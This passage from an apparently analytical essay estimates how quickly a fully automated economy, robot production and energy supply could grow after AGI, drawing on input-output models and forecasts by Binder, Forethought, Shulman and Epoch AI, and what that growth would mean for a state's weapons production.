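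| All-electric, nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All-electric, solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Six-month wait for buildings, one month for equipment, mining and drilling need twice the equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Same as previous row, with consumption chosen by the Ramsey model | 0.32 | 26 months |

Sunlight and waste heat set an outer limit on energy use. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Shulman puts human energy use at around 10^13 watts and the solar energy reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17. Capturing 5–10 percent of that solar energy would provide 1,000–2,000 times as much as people use today. Nuclear plants could not raise the limit much, because their waste heat would warm the planet. If energy use grew in step with output, the world economy would reach this limit in 10 or 11 years if it doubled every year, and in 26–29 years if it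 grew at 30 percent. A ten-year projection would therefore come close to the limit with yearly doubling but stay well below it at 20 or 30 percent growth.

### Changing how factories work

All these rates assume that factories keep using 2017 methods, with robots in place of workers. Binder considers this conservative, because manufacturers designed those methods for human workers at human wages. In the third part of his series, he lets the methods change without assuming any new inventions and estimates a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

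Some of the gain comes from dropping things that only people need, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. Binder is most confident about this change. Together with faster construction, it gives a rate of 0.88 per year. Building cheaper machines that wear out sooner adds further gains. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because it is a negligible part of the total stock for nearly all of its life.

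Returning to older production methods could also speed up growth. Over the past 70 years, US manufacturers have saved labour by using more machinery, and the economy's maximum growth rate under free labour has more than halved as a result. If robot labour is cheap, a steel mill with 50 robot workers and little machinery could be a better investment than one with five workers and a lot of machinery. Binder could compare only 97 of the 398 industries with their older counterparts. His estimates of how much cheaper each type of equipment could become are weaker still, because they came from Anthropic's AI model Claude without supporting measurements. The range of 1 to 2 per year is therefore much less certain than the 0.56 and 0.79 from the 2017 tables.

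The fourth part looks at better technology, starting with energy. A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy that went into building it. If payback takes T years, an economy that depends on the system cannot grow faster than 1/T per year. In an all-electric economy that uses current solar panels, the electricity industry's payback time is about 1.6 years, far longer than that of the other industries Binder lists. This limits growth to 0.64 per year, and the whole economy grows at only 0.48 per year.

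Binder then designs a much lighter solar system. Robots would unroll thin plastic sheets of solar cells on the ground, and each part would need to last only a year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the energy payback time is about 10 days. Adding the energy and time needed to build the factories gives a shortest doubling time of about 16 days for energy production alone. The design relies on cells that nobody yet makes at scale. Robots, vehicles and computer chips also have longer supply chains, which could slow growth more than energy production does. Even if energy were free, the growth rate with current technology would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

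### Estimates from robots and biology

Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly robots could double in number. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added \$2.6 trillion of value using \$5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints both figures as billions). At that rate, the sector would take about two years to produce new capital worth as much as its existing capital. Davidson and his co-author Rose Hadshar then consider construction time and labour costs, which would lengthen the estimate, and round-the-clock operation, which would shorten it. They expect AI management to cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, and settle on about a year or less.

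The two-year starting point is a payback time, not a doubling time. If new factories immediately start producing more factories, the stock doubles in ln 2 (about 0.69) times the payback time, so the same data would give a doubling time of 1.4 years before allowing for wear. But the ratio covers only manufacturing, and factories also depend on power stations and mines, which need more equipment per dollar of output. Binder's method is the better version of the same idea because it uses input–output tables, which include these suppliers.

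The second method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about \$40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do \$240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost \$100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price assumes robot makers can spread the cost of a factory over many years. If they normally spread it over ten years but robot numbers double in one, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate of the doubling time to one or two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. They put less weight on this method. The note's conclusions also vary, from "on the order of a year" in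 the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods of doubling about every two years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Evidence from other industries suggests that robot numbers would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first eightfold increase takes three years, the next 18 months and the one after that nine months. This pattern would produce infinite growth within six years if it continued forever, so some physical limit must stop it. Their extrapolation to the largest number of robots the Earth could power gives doubling times from a few days down to less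 than a second, depending on the learning rate. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, and they rely instead on comparisons with animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

Shulman also starts from biology, pointing out in Wiblin and Harris that cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, using energy from the sun. These organisms show that complex physical systems can copy themselves quickly. They are a poor guide to industry, however, because an industrial economy must make a much wider range of things than a plant does, from turbines to computer chips.

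Shulman's stronger evidence comes from payback times. An advanced AI chip cost about \$30,000 when he spoke in 2024, equal to 300 hours of skilled work at \$100 an hour. An industrial robot cost \$50,000–100,000 and could replace several workers if AI controlled it well enough. The best solar panels in sunny places generated as much energy as it took to make them in about eight months. Shulman acknowledges that rapid expansion would raise these costs. The chipmaker TSMC had about \$100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and \$70 billion of revenue, so it could not have paid for a second set of factories from one year's sales. He expects AI labour to be valuable enough that buyers would pay much more for chips. But high prices do not by themselves produce more chipmaking machines, and researchers disagree about whether chips would hold back growth.

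The price of solar power has fallen from \$1,800 to about \$1 per watt since the 1950s. Shulman then allows for another tenfold improvement in solar technology and arrives at a one-month doubling time for energy. Wiblin summarises Shulman's view as being that the whole economy would double "every couple of months or something like that". Shulman thought a transition of this general kind was more likely than not to begin within 20 years.

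| Method | Main assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Input–output tables (*The AI Industrial Explosion*) | 2017 methods, everything reinvested, no construction delays | 11–15 months |
| Input–output tables (Binder) | Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Input–output tables with changed methods (Binder) | No new inventions, everything reinvested | 4–8 months |
| Factory output compared with factory cost (Forethought) | Current physical technology, AI management | About a year or less |
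| Robot payback time (Forethought) | Robots twice as productive as an average worker, new factories needed | About a year or less |
| Biology and payback times (Wiblin and Harris) | Large improvements in technology | A few months |

The estimates that assume current technology all put the doubling time at about a year. Their agreement is not strong evidence, because Binder helped suggest Forethought's first method and all the estimates assume that machines can do the work. The shorter doubling times depend on changes to methods and technology that nobody has tried on this scale. For a military projection, a year is a reasonable estimate of the fastest doubling time soon after industry has adjusted to full automation. Forecasters should treat doublings within months as a separate scenario.

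### Weak points of the input–output method

Input–output analysis assumes that industries keep buying the same inputs in the same proportions. It has worked over short periods. According to Binder, Leontief's 1945 projection of US steel requirements for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points, but the economy was still roughly the same kind in 1950. An economy that doubled yearly for five years would be 32 times larger, with robots in every plant and very different prices. Better methods would probably speed up growth, while scarcer materials would slow it down. Input–output tables alone can't show which effect would be larger after several doublings.

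Using dollars instead of tons distorts the estimate less than it might seem. In the toy economy, suppose a machine costs \$1 million and a unit of energy costs \$100,000. A dollar's worth of machines then needs 20 cents' worth of energy, and a dollar's worth of yearly energy output needs \$2.50 worth of power-plant machines. Multiplying 0.2 by 2.5 gives 0.5, the same half machine as before. If the price of energy doubles, the two numbers become 0.4 and 1.25, and their product is still 0.5.

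The prices cancel out only if each industry makes one kind of good and charges every customer the same price. Ireland's estimate is distorted, for example, because multinational companies book profits there that they earned elsewhere, which makes Irish industry appear to produce a lot with little equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a growth rate of 1.14 per year for Ireland, more than twice the US figure in the same data. The US tables have a milder version of this problem because the equipment data cover only about 70 broad industries. A maker of specialised machine tools is assigned the average for its whole group, so the results do not reflect it if one product in that group is unusually slow to make.

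Binder also assumes the economy does not trade. That assumption fits a state preparing for war, which may lose access to foreign suppliers. But in the calculation, the state already has the mix of industries it needs. A country that now imports its magnets or machine tools would first have to build factories to make them.

The objection that demand would limit growth is weaker. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double more than three times before consumers had all they wanted.

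The estimate depends most on the assumption that machines can do all the work. Binder describes 20-fold growth with people still doing one task in 20. At a continuous growth rate of 0.59 per year, that would take about five years, and he expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

His figure holds only if every displaced worker can do the remaining job. If that job is fitting and testing precision parts, and only one in ten displaced workers can learn it, the share of workers doing it would rise from 5 percent to 14.5 percent, and production could grow only 2.9-fold. The economy would reach this limit in less than two years. Weapons production therefore depends on how many people can do the tasks that machines cannot, as well as on how many such tasks remain.

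### What growth of 20–30 percent would imply

Growth of 20 and 30 percent a year corresponds to continuous rates of 0.18 and 0.26, about a quarter and a third of Binder's 0.79. But Binder's figure is a ceiling for an economy that reinvests everything, so the models differ less than these rates do. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, which gave 30 percent growth at a savings rate of 20 percent, would give about 150 percent if the economy saved everything.

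High consumption could therefore account for the whole difference. If an economy's growth is roughly its maximum rate times the share of output it reinvests after replacing worn-out equipment, the required shares are as follows:

| Maximum growth rate per year | Reinvested for 20% growth | Reinvested for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (no delays) | 23% | 33% |
| 0.59 (construction delays, costlier mining) | 31% | 44% |
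| 0.40 (solar with batteries, construction delays) | 46% | 66% |

The 0.40 figure is a rough illustration that applies Binder's construction delays to his solar economy. In that case, an economy could be fully automated, reinvest about half of its net output and still grow only a little over 20 percent a year.

Regulation could also keep growth in this range, but ordinary delays probably would not be enough. According to the description of Moorhouse's interview, roughly annual doubling holds even under "heavy regulation". Extending Binder's table of construction delays suggests that buildings would have to stand unused for about seven years to bring growth down from 0.79 per year to 30 percent. A limit on how much companies could build, such as a cap on new power stations or industrial land, would work far better. Binder doubts that such limits would last, because a country that refused to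 automate would watch less restrictive rivals become much richer.

Partial automation is the third possibility. Once people become the bottleneck, output can grow only as fast as the share of work that needs them shrinks. For output to grow 30 percent a year, that share would have to fall 23 percent a year, for example from one task in 20 to one in 26. AI could also make human workers more productive before robots are ready. Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing manual workers, running firms better and moving office workers into manual jobs. Spread over ten years, that increase would be 26 percent growth a year.

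The tenfold figure looks too high. It includes a threefold gain from bringing average firms up to the level of the best. Using data on US factories, Binder finds that better management, research, computing and training could close only about a third of the gap between average and top plants, for a gain of a little over 10 percent, though the two measures are not identical. Without the threefold gain, Forethought's remaining factors would raise output only about fourfold, or 15 percent a year over a decade.

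Two states whose economies both grow at 30 percent could have very different capacities to rearm, depending on why they grow at that rate. If an economy is fully automated and people consume most of its output, the government could divert many of those goods from consumers to arms factories without slowing growth, or reinvest more and grow faster than 30 percent. If growth is limited by a shortage of workers for tasks that machines cannot do, cutting consumption would free up fewer useful resources, and arms factories would compete with the rest of industry for the same workers.

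## Estimating the delay before output takes off

An economy can double every year only if it already has the right mix of industries, and the US economy today does not. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, construction, machinery, motor vehicles, electronics, primary metals and fabricated metal parts together make up about 10 percent of US output, but would make up about 62 percent at the maximum growth rate. The share of primary metals would rise from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. These shares are in current dollars, and prices would shift as the economy rebalanced, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

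Even if AI and robots took over every job tomorrow, the country would still have too few machine tools, smelters and power stations to double its output in a year. It would first have to use the ones it has to build more. The transition period is the time from full automation until industry grows near its maximum rate. Binder estimates it with a simple equation and with a model of 71 industries.

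### A small automated sector in a large economy

In the simple version, investors set up fully automated factories that reinvest everything they make. The rest of the economy keeps its present size and sends the automated sector a fixed fraction of GDP each year in equipment and buildings. The sector's capital K then grows according to

dK/dt = gK + sY

Here g is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which the sector can expand from its own output. Y is the yearly output of the existing economy, and s is the fraction of it that goes to the automated sector. If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

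K(t) = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector also produces Y. If a dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, the sector needs capital of kY. Setting K(t) equal to kY and solving for t gives the time to the first doubling:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

Binder takes 13 percent of GDP as a rough upper limit for s. Private investment is about 18 percent of US GDP, and physical capital such as structures, equipment and housing accounts for 13 percentage points of that. Most of the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services, which are of no use to a robot factory. Output doubles in about five years if s is 13 percent, and in about twelve if s is 0.1 percent.

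Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only about seven years because s is inside the logarithm. The automated sector soon grows mainly from its own output, so halving the outside supply costs it about one extra doubling time, and a 130-fold cut is about seven halvings. As an illustration, setting g to 0.6 per year and k to 3 comes close to Binder's results:

| Share of GDP sent to the automated sector | Years to the first doubling |
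|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 |

Binder calls the effect of s weak, which is fair for the date at which one economy doubles, but s has a strong effect on how two states compare. In the formula for K(t), the size of the automated sector is proportional to s at every date. A state that invests 13 percent of GDP therefore always has ten times as much automated industry as an equally large rival that invests 1.3 percent, even though its first doubling comes less than four years earlier.

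Growth also starts slowly. With 13 percent invested, total output in the illustration rises by 6 percent in the first year and by 10, 17, 26 and 38 percent in the next four. Growth reaches Cotra's range of 20–30 percent only in the fourth year after full automation, and Davidson's threshold only in the fifth.

The equation's main flaw is that it treats all capital as interchangeable. It lets investors spend 13 percent of GDP on machine tools in the first year, although the whole machinery industry accounts for 1.1 percent of output.

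### Rebuilding the economy industry by industry

The larger model removes that flaw. Binder again uses the 2017 US input–output tables, but with 71 broad industries, because the calculation was too slow with about 400. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of every industry's capacity to use and where to build more. No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows. New investment can use only what remains after industries have taken their inputs, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied households with as much as they consume today. Foreign trade continues at its present level, but the country has to make all the additional equipment itself.

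If the planner's final goal is far enough ahead, it hardly affects what to build in the early years. The turnpike theorem shows that the quickest way to a very large output of almost any product is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the product near the end, much as drivers take a motorway for most of a long trip. This applies to military goods too, but a state that may have to fight at short notice has to switch earlier.

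Binder measures progress by the output of electricity and other utilities, his proxy for the size of the economy. The table gives the number of years after full automation:

| Assumptions | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current plant hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at expected cost, current plant hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at expected cost, emergency hours | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

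Paying for robots and computing adds only a few months to the delay. Longer hours shorten it by much more, partly because existing plants can make more equipment from the first day. Even so, energy output cannot double within two years in any of these cases.

Later doublings come faster because the economy by then has the right industries. The third doubling takes 1.5 years at current hours and 1.1 years at emergency hours, close to the model's long-run doubling times of 1.3 and 1.0 years.

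Utilities are the slowest to double of the industries that matter most for growth. Energy production is already a large part of the economy, so there is less slack to redirect, and power stations need a lot of equipment for what they produce. Machinery and primary metals double within months because the US makes so little of them now. An arms programme could therefore draw on a much bigger machine-tool industry well before energy output had doubled. But new power stations and steel mills need those machine tools too, so each tool that goes to an arms plant slows the industrial build-up.

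### Construction time and savings

The figures above leave out construction time. Binder next adds a construction lag and limits the share of output that the economy saves. Each cell in the table gives the years until energy output reaches twice and four times today's level, at emergency hours:

| Share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 / about 3.8 | 4.1 / 6.0 | about 5.6 / 7.8 |
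| 50% | 2.6 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 / 6.6 | 5.3 / 8.5 | 6.7 / over 10 |

If half of output is saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years with a half-year lag and about six years with a one-year lag. With the half-year lag, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Binder thinks the average lag would be about 0.3–0.5 years if robot crews worked around the clock, which is shorter than most builders manage today. He considers a first doubling in four to five years most plausible.

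Saving more than about 70 percent of output does not make growth any faster, because in the early years the economy cannot turn most of its output into factories, however much consumption people give up. A country that stopped buying haircuts and restaurant meals would not gain any machine tools, and the few plants that make machine tools can expand only at a limited rate. Even when Binder holds consumption at today's level and reinvests everything else, the savings rate does not pass 60 percent until about the second year. As output grows, it approaches 90 percent by the fourth.

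A state that expects a war might try to speed up growth by demolishing assets it doesn't need. The US has roughly \$50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which a fast-growing economy would need far less of. Binder lets the planner demolish these assets and reuse a fraction of their components. Even if that fraction is unrealistically high, the first doubling comes at most a few months sooner. People are still using most of the assets, and a house contains little that would help equip a steel mill. Delaying purchases of durable goods such as cars also has a negligible effect, because these goods make up less than 2 percent of consumption.

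Binder rules out any fall in living standards, but a government at war might accept one. Its gain would still be limited, because most of what households would give up is not industrial equipment.

### Using human workers better

AI could raise physical output before robots are ready. In the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes, AI systems direct human labourers. Workers might wear phones or other sensors so that an AI system can watch the job and advise each of them as they work. The AI could also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and coordinate large projects by tracking everyone's progress and adjusting the plan.

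Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains to estimate the effect:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average, and US labourers' pay ranges from \$13 to \$26 an hour |
| Better-run organisations | About 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
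| More manual workers | About 2× | AI takes over office work, and the people who did it move to manual jobs |

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. A forum version of the essay puts the tenfold rise "within a few years", because Forethought expects this stage to need advances only in AI's cognitive abilities. If the rise took five years, output would grow 58 percent a year. They add that the actual pace would depend on regulation and how well people adapt.

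The multiplication leaves out the stock of machines. Doubling both the number of workers and their productivity quadruples labour, but in the production function used earlier, where labour has an exponent of 0.7, this raises output only 2.6-fold if the stock of machines stays the same. The threefold gain from better management would make up much of the difference, but Binder's factory data suggest that most of that gain is unachievable. Even a 2.6-fold rise would require more raw materials and electricity, and power stations take years to build.

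AI-directed labour could still shorten the transition by putting more and better workers on construction sites. But a forecaster should not multiply Binder's results by ten, because doubling the manual workforce without doubling the machines means running plants in more shifts, and his emergency figures already include longer hours.

Binder expects people to crowd into factories during the boom. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. A defence ministry that began to rearm then would pay more for each weapon, although the same goods would later become very cheap.

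### How quickly robots could arrive

The number of robots in Binder's model rises from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth at emergency hours. He checks this growth against *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study of the robot supply chain published by the research group Epoch AI. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, then ask which parts would run out first if demand suddenly became enormous.

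Most parts would not limit the production of humanoid robots. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output to 10–30 times its current level by 2030, which would support 5–15 million humanoids a year.

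Building a new robot factory could take six to nine months in China but would take two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing US car plant takes six to ten months. Labour would be a smaller problem. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's largest plants, but only about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000–120,000 people to run the lines.

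The study's overall forecast is more cautious than the range for reducers. If the surge came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

The forecasts are for robots made per year, while Binder counts all robots in use. To compare them, suppose world production starts at 200,000 a year when demand surges and grows at a steady rate for four years, reaching one of the forecast levels after three. Factories would then build 4–8 million robots over the four years in the clearly achievable case and 13–28 million in the plausible case, a range that includes Binder's 20 million.

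Epoch AI's figures cover the whole world and Binder's model covers only the United States, which weakens the match between them. To have 20 million robots by the fourth year, the US would need most of the world's production and would depend on a supply chain in which Chinese companies are expanding fastest. However, Denain and Rivière assume that human managers and workers run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots; full automation would remove both restrictions.

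Robot hands are a further uncertainty. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most manufacturers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Warehouse work doesn't need such hands, according to the study, but fitting and assembling machine parts might. Binder responds that a capable AI system can do a great deal with a simple gripper.

A moderate shortage of robots would not change his result much. Robots in his model eventually double about once a year, so a country with half the expected number would be roughly a year behind.

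### Delays and head starts outside the model

The model assumes a planner who knows the best path and starts on it at once, whereas investors may wait to see whether the first automated factories make money. The model also omits permits, which power stations and mines usually need. Early automated projects would probably take longer than later ones, because builders would still be learning how to use robots. A complete halt at the start would push back every date in the tables by the length of the halt. If permits held up all new power stations for two years, energy output would double after more than six years instead of 4.3. Partial hesitation would act more like a smaller s in the simple equation.

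Wartime experience also points to a delay of years. Denain and Rivière note that the US took four years to build a synthetic-rubber industry from almost nothing in the Second World War, despite massive government funding.

Chip production could be another early obstacle. A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, a forum version of the first part of Binder's series, wrote that many people expect slow growth in chipmaking to hold back an industrial explosion, though the commenter thought this unlikely to prevent a fast one. Someone, evidently Binder, replied that chipmaking is too small a part of the total capital stock to limit an economy already arranged for growth. Chipmaking could still limit growth during the transition period, when the country has only the chip plants it starts with. A model with 71 industries cannot show such a shortage because it combines chipmakers with other electronics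 manufacturers.

Some of the model's assumptions make the delay too long. When Binder adds a construction lag, he assumes no projects are already under way, so no new capacity opens until the first lag has passed. A real economy always has some plants close to completion. His model also rules out importing extra machine tools. A single state could do this if its suppliers were willing, though states could not all do it at once.

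Investment made before AGI could shorten the delay the most. By the time AI can do every job, companies will probably have spent years automating factories and expanding the industries that supply them. In the earlier illustration, an automated sector that starts from nothing takes 4.5 years to match the existing economy. If it already produces a tenth as much as the existing economy when full automation arrives, it takes three years. A state that had made no such investment would therefore be a year and a half behind a rival that had, even if both reached AGI on the same day.

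Binder leaves these effects out because he considers them at least as uncertain as the construction lags. His range of four to five years therefore covers only part of the uncertainty. Allowing two years on either side would be reasonable, though nobody has calculated that margin.

### Projections of five years or less

The delay has its greatest effect on short projections. The table compares energy output five years after full automation with the result of steady growth. The first three rows interpolate between Binder's published dates:

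| Assumption | Output after five years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Emergency hours, no construction lag, everything above today's consumption reinvested | About 8 |
| Emergency hours, half-year lag, half of output saved | About 2.5 |
| Emergency hours, one-year lag, 30% of output saved | Less than 2 |
| Steady growth of 20% a year | 2.5 |
| Steady growth of 30% a year | 3.7 |
| Doubling every year from the start | 32 |

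Assuming yearly doubling from the first day would overestimate output after five years about 13-fold compared with the second row. Steady growth of 20 percent a year gives the right output at that point but puts too much of the growth in the early years. Over ten years, the second-row case would reach at least 11 times today's output if later doublings took no longer than the second. That is equivalent to growth of about 27 percent a year. The 20–30 percent range therefore fairly describes the average pace after full automation, even for an economy that eventually grows much faster.

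For the first two or three years, weapons output depends mostly on existing plants, how many hours they run and how much of their output the state takes. Machinery is the main exception, since its output can expand within months. If full automation came at the start of 2030, with a half-year lag and half of output saved, energy output would double by spring 2034 and quadruple by summer 2036. A projection that ends in 2031 should not include an industrial explosion in its central case, even if the forecaster expects AGI by 2030.

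## What researchers have projected for weapons

Few of the researchers who project an industrial explosion estimate weapons output. Most estimate how fast industry could grow, then infer in a sentence or two that arms production would grow with it. Some give numbers of robots or drones, but mostly as illustrations. The most detailed figures come from a study of robot supply chains that does not assume explosive growth.

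### Input–output tables and mobilisation

According to Binder, American war planners funded Leontief's input–output tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to arms in a war with the Soviet Union. The tables suit that question because an order for shells creates demand far beyond the shell factory. For example, steelmakers need electricity, and power companies need steel.

Let A be the matrix of inputs per unit of output from Binder's growth equation, and let f list the finished goods that the government and households want. Total output x then has to satisfy

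x = Ax + f, which gives x = (I − A)^(−1) f

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose a government orders \$10 billion of shells a year. In this invented example, a dollar's worth of shells takes 30 cents of steel and 10 cents of electricity. A dollar's worth of steel takes 10 cents of other steel and 20 cents of electricity, and a dollar's worth of electricity takes 5 cents of steel. The shell factories themselves buy \$3 billion of steel and \$1 billion of electricity, but solving the equation gives totals of \$3.43 billion and \$1.69 billion. A planner who looked only at the factories' own purchases would provide about 40 percent too little electricity.

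Comparing these totals with existing capacity shows which industry would delay the arms programme. Binder could therefore have used his tables to project shells as well as factories if he had chosen a military budget and a list of weapons, but he used them only to estimate growth.

The history of electricity supports the idea that a general-purpose technology can raise weapons production. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of such technologies and military power, describes how electric manufacturing and arms production became closely connected. During the First World War, the US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres to leave more for arms makers. During the Second World War, British electrical manufacturers ran state-financed "shadow factories" that built aircraft in large numbers. American industry made more than 250,000 planes, more than Britain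 and Germany combined. The study also notes that Allied bombing planners made Germany's electricity supply one of their highest priorities because so much German industry depended on it.

Electrification took a long time. In German manufacturing, electric power's share of total horsepower rose from 20 percent in 1907 to 76 percent in 1933. This history doesn't show how much of the American total was due to electricity, because the United States also had a larger economy than either country and its factories were out of reach of enemy bombers.

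Mark Gubrud connected arms races with self-replicating production in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Shulman prefers not to rely on nanotechnology, because its feasibility is disputed and he thinks ordinary robots lead to many of the same conclusions.

### Converting car factories

Shulman gave his best-known production figures in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, where he described how an explosion in AI capabilities could reach the physical world. Carmakers produce more than 60 million cars a year and take in over \$2 trillion, while robot makers produce only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots, worth tens of billions of dollars. Shulman proposed converting car plants to make robots. He said they could make a billion human-size robots a year if they produced the same weight of machinery as now. An industry ten times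 larger, equal to about a third of today's economy, could make 10 billion.

His precedent is the Second World War, when American manufacturers took several years to convert civilian plants to military production. He expects conversion to be faster with AI, because it could plan every step and direct inexperienced workers through headsets.

The billion-robot figure is based on weight. If a car weighs 1.5 tonnes, 60 million cars weigh 90 million tonnes, which is 90 kilograms for each of a billion robots. But a kilogram of robot is harder to make than a kilogram of car. Other ways of converting the same industry give much lower numbers:

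| What stays the same after conversion | Robots per year |
|---|---|
| Weight of output | 1 billion |
| Revenue, at \$5,000 per robot | 400 million |
| Revenue, at \$30,000 per robot | 67 million |
| Factory floor space | 54 million |

Only the first row is Shulman's own result. He suggested that robot makers might get costs down to \$5,000, excluding the expense of building factories very quickly. The \$30,000 is Binder's assumed price. The last row uses Denain and Rivière's estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, compared with 0.1 vehicles in a car plant. They extrapolated from a single factory, and AI might design a more compact one. At the estimated density, a converted car plant would make about nine robots for every ten cars it used to make, whereas Shulman's figure requires about 17 robots for every car.

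Parts would also run short, since a billion humanoids a year would need about 2,000 times today's output of the scarcest precision reducers.

Even the lowest figure, 54 million robots a year, would add as much labour as about 216 million workers. This assumes that each robot does one worker's job around the clock, or about four times the hours of a normal working week. A billion is only a little over four doublings from 54 million, so Shulman's figure is more plausible as a level that industry might reach after several years of fast growth than as the output of today's car plants.

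In Shulman's account, these robots build factories and more robots, and none of them is a weapon. A military forecaster should count them as potential labour for arms plants, then estimate separately how many weapons those plants could produce.

### Drones, interceptors and warheads

Shulman extended his argument from industry to weapons a year later, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He argued that if energy and materials grow by several orders of magnitude, the mass of military equipment can grow by as much. He gave no other rule for converting industrial growth into military output. He also did not specify what share of industrial activity would go to the military, though he said that an arms competition could take up a significant part of it.

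One of Shulman's examples is a force of 100 billion drones the size of insects or mice. He said they would have to act on their own because no state could supply a human operator for each, and radio signals might not reach them. Trillions of drones would amount to hundreds or thousands for every person on Earth. Shulman considers it fairly plausible that such drones could kill more people per dollar than nuclear weapons.

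Whether 100 billion drones is a realistic number depends on whether one measures by count or by weight. Manufacturers made about 16 million drones in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, so 100 billion would take more than 6,000 years at that rate. But if each weighed one gram, together they would weigh 100,000 tonnes, about a thousandth of the weight of the cars made in a year. The swarm would need little metal but enormous numbers of tiny motors, batteries and chips. Building it therefore depends more on miniaturisation than on economic growth, so multiplying today's drone output by a growth rate would not show when a state could do it.

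Shulman also suggested that a state could have thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, which would undermine nuclear deterrence. This example does depend on growth. If the state started with one interceptor per missile, its stock grew in step with its economy, and the enemy built no more missiles, reaching a thousand per missile would take ten doublings, or about 26 years at 30 percent annual growth. Reaching ten thousand would take about 13 doublings, or 35 years. After ten years, the state would have about 14 interceptors per missile.

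Fourteen interceptors might be enough to stop one missile. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the missile would get past all 14 less than 1 percent of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a good decoy or a design flaw could defeat every interceptor at once. The enemy could also build more missiles or deliver its warheads another way.

Another of Shulman's examples assumes that machinery doubles 12 times in a year, a 4,096-fold increase. The same increase would take 32 years at 30 percent growth and 46 years at 20 percent. His military examples therefore describe an economy near the end of an industrial explosion and are poor guides to what a state could build in ten years at the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson used.

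He also expects better weapons. He recalled that the casualty ratio in the 1991 Gulf War was hundreds or even a thousand to one in favour of the US-led coalition, and attributed this largely to guided munitions. Training, terrain and control of the air also differed, so the ratio overstates what guidance alone achieved. It is still a good reason not to measure military strength by counting weapons.

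The assumption that weapons grow in proportion to economic output is hard to apply to nuclear warheads. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and they list drone swarms and new weapons of mass destruction among the dangers. They also mention the possibility of a thousand times more warheads in a much larger world economy. If warheads kept pace with output, a thousandfold increase would take 26 years at 30 percent annual growth, or 38 years at 20 percent.

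Nuclear arsenals have not kept pace with economic growth in the past. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, although its economy has nearly tripled. States decide how many warheads to build based on what they think deterrence requires and what they have agreed with their rivals. The thousandfold figure is therefore better read as what a larger economy could afford than as a forecast of what states would build.

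### Counts based on production data

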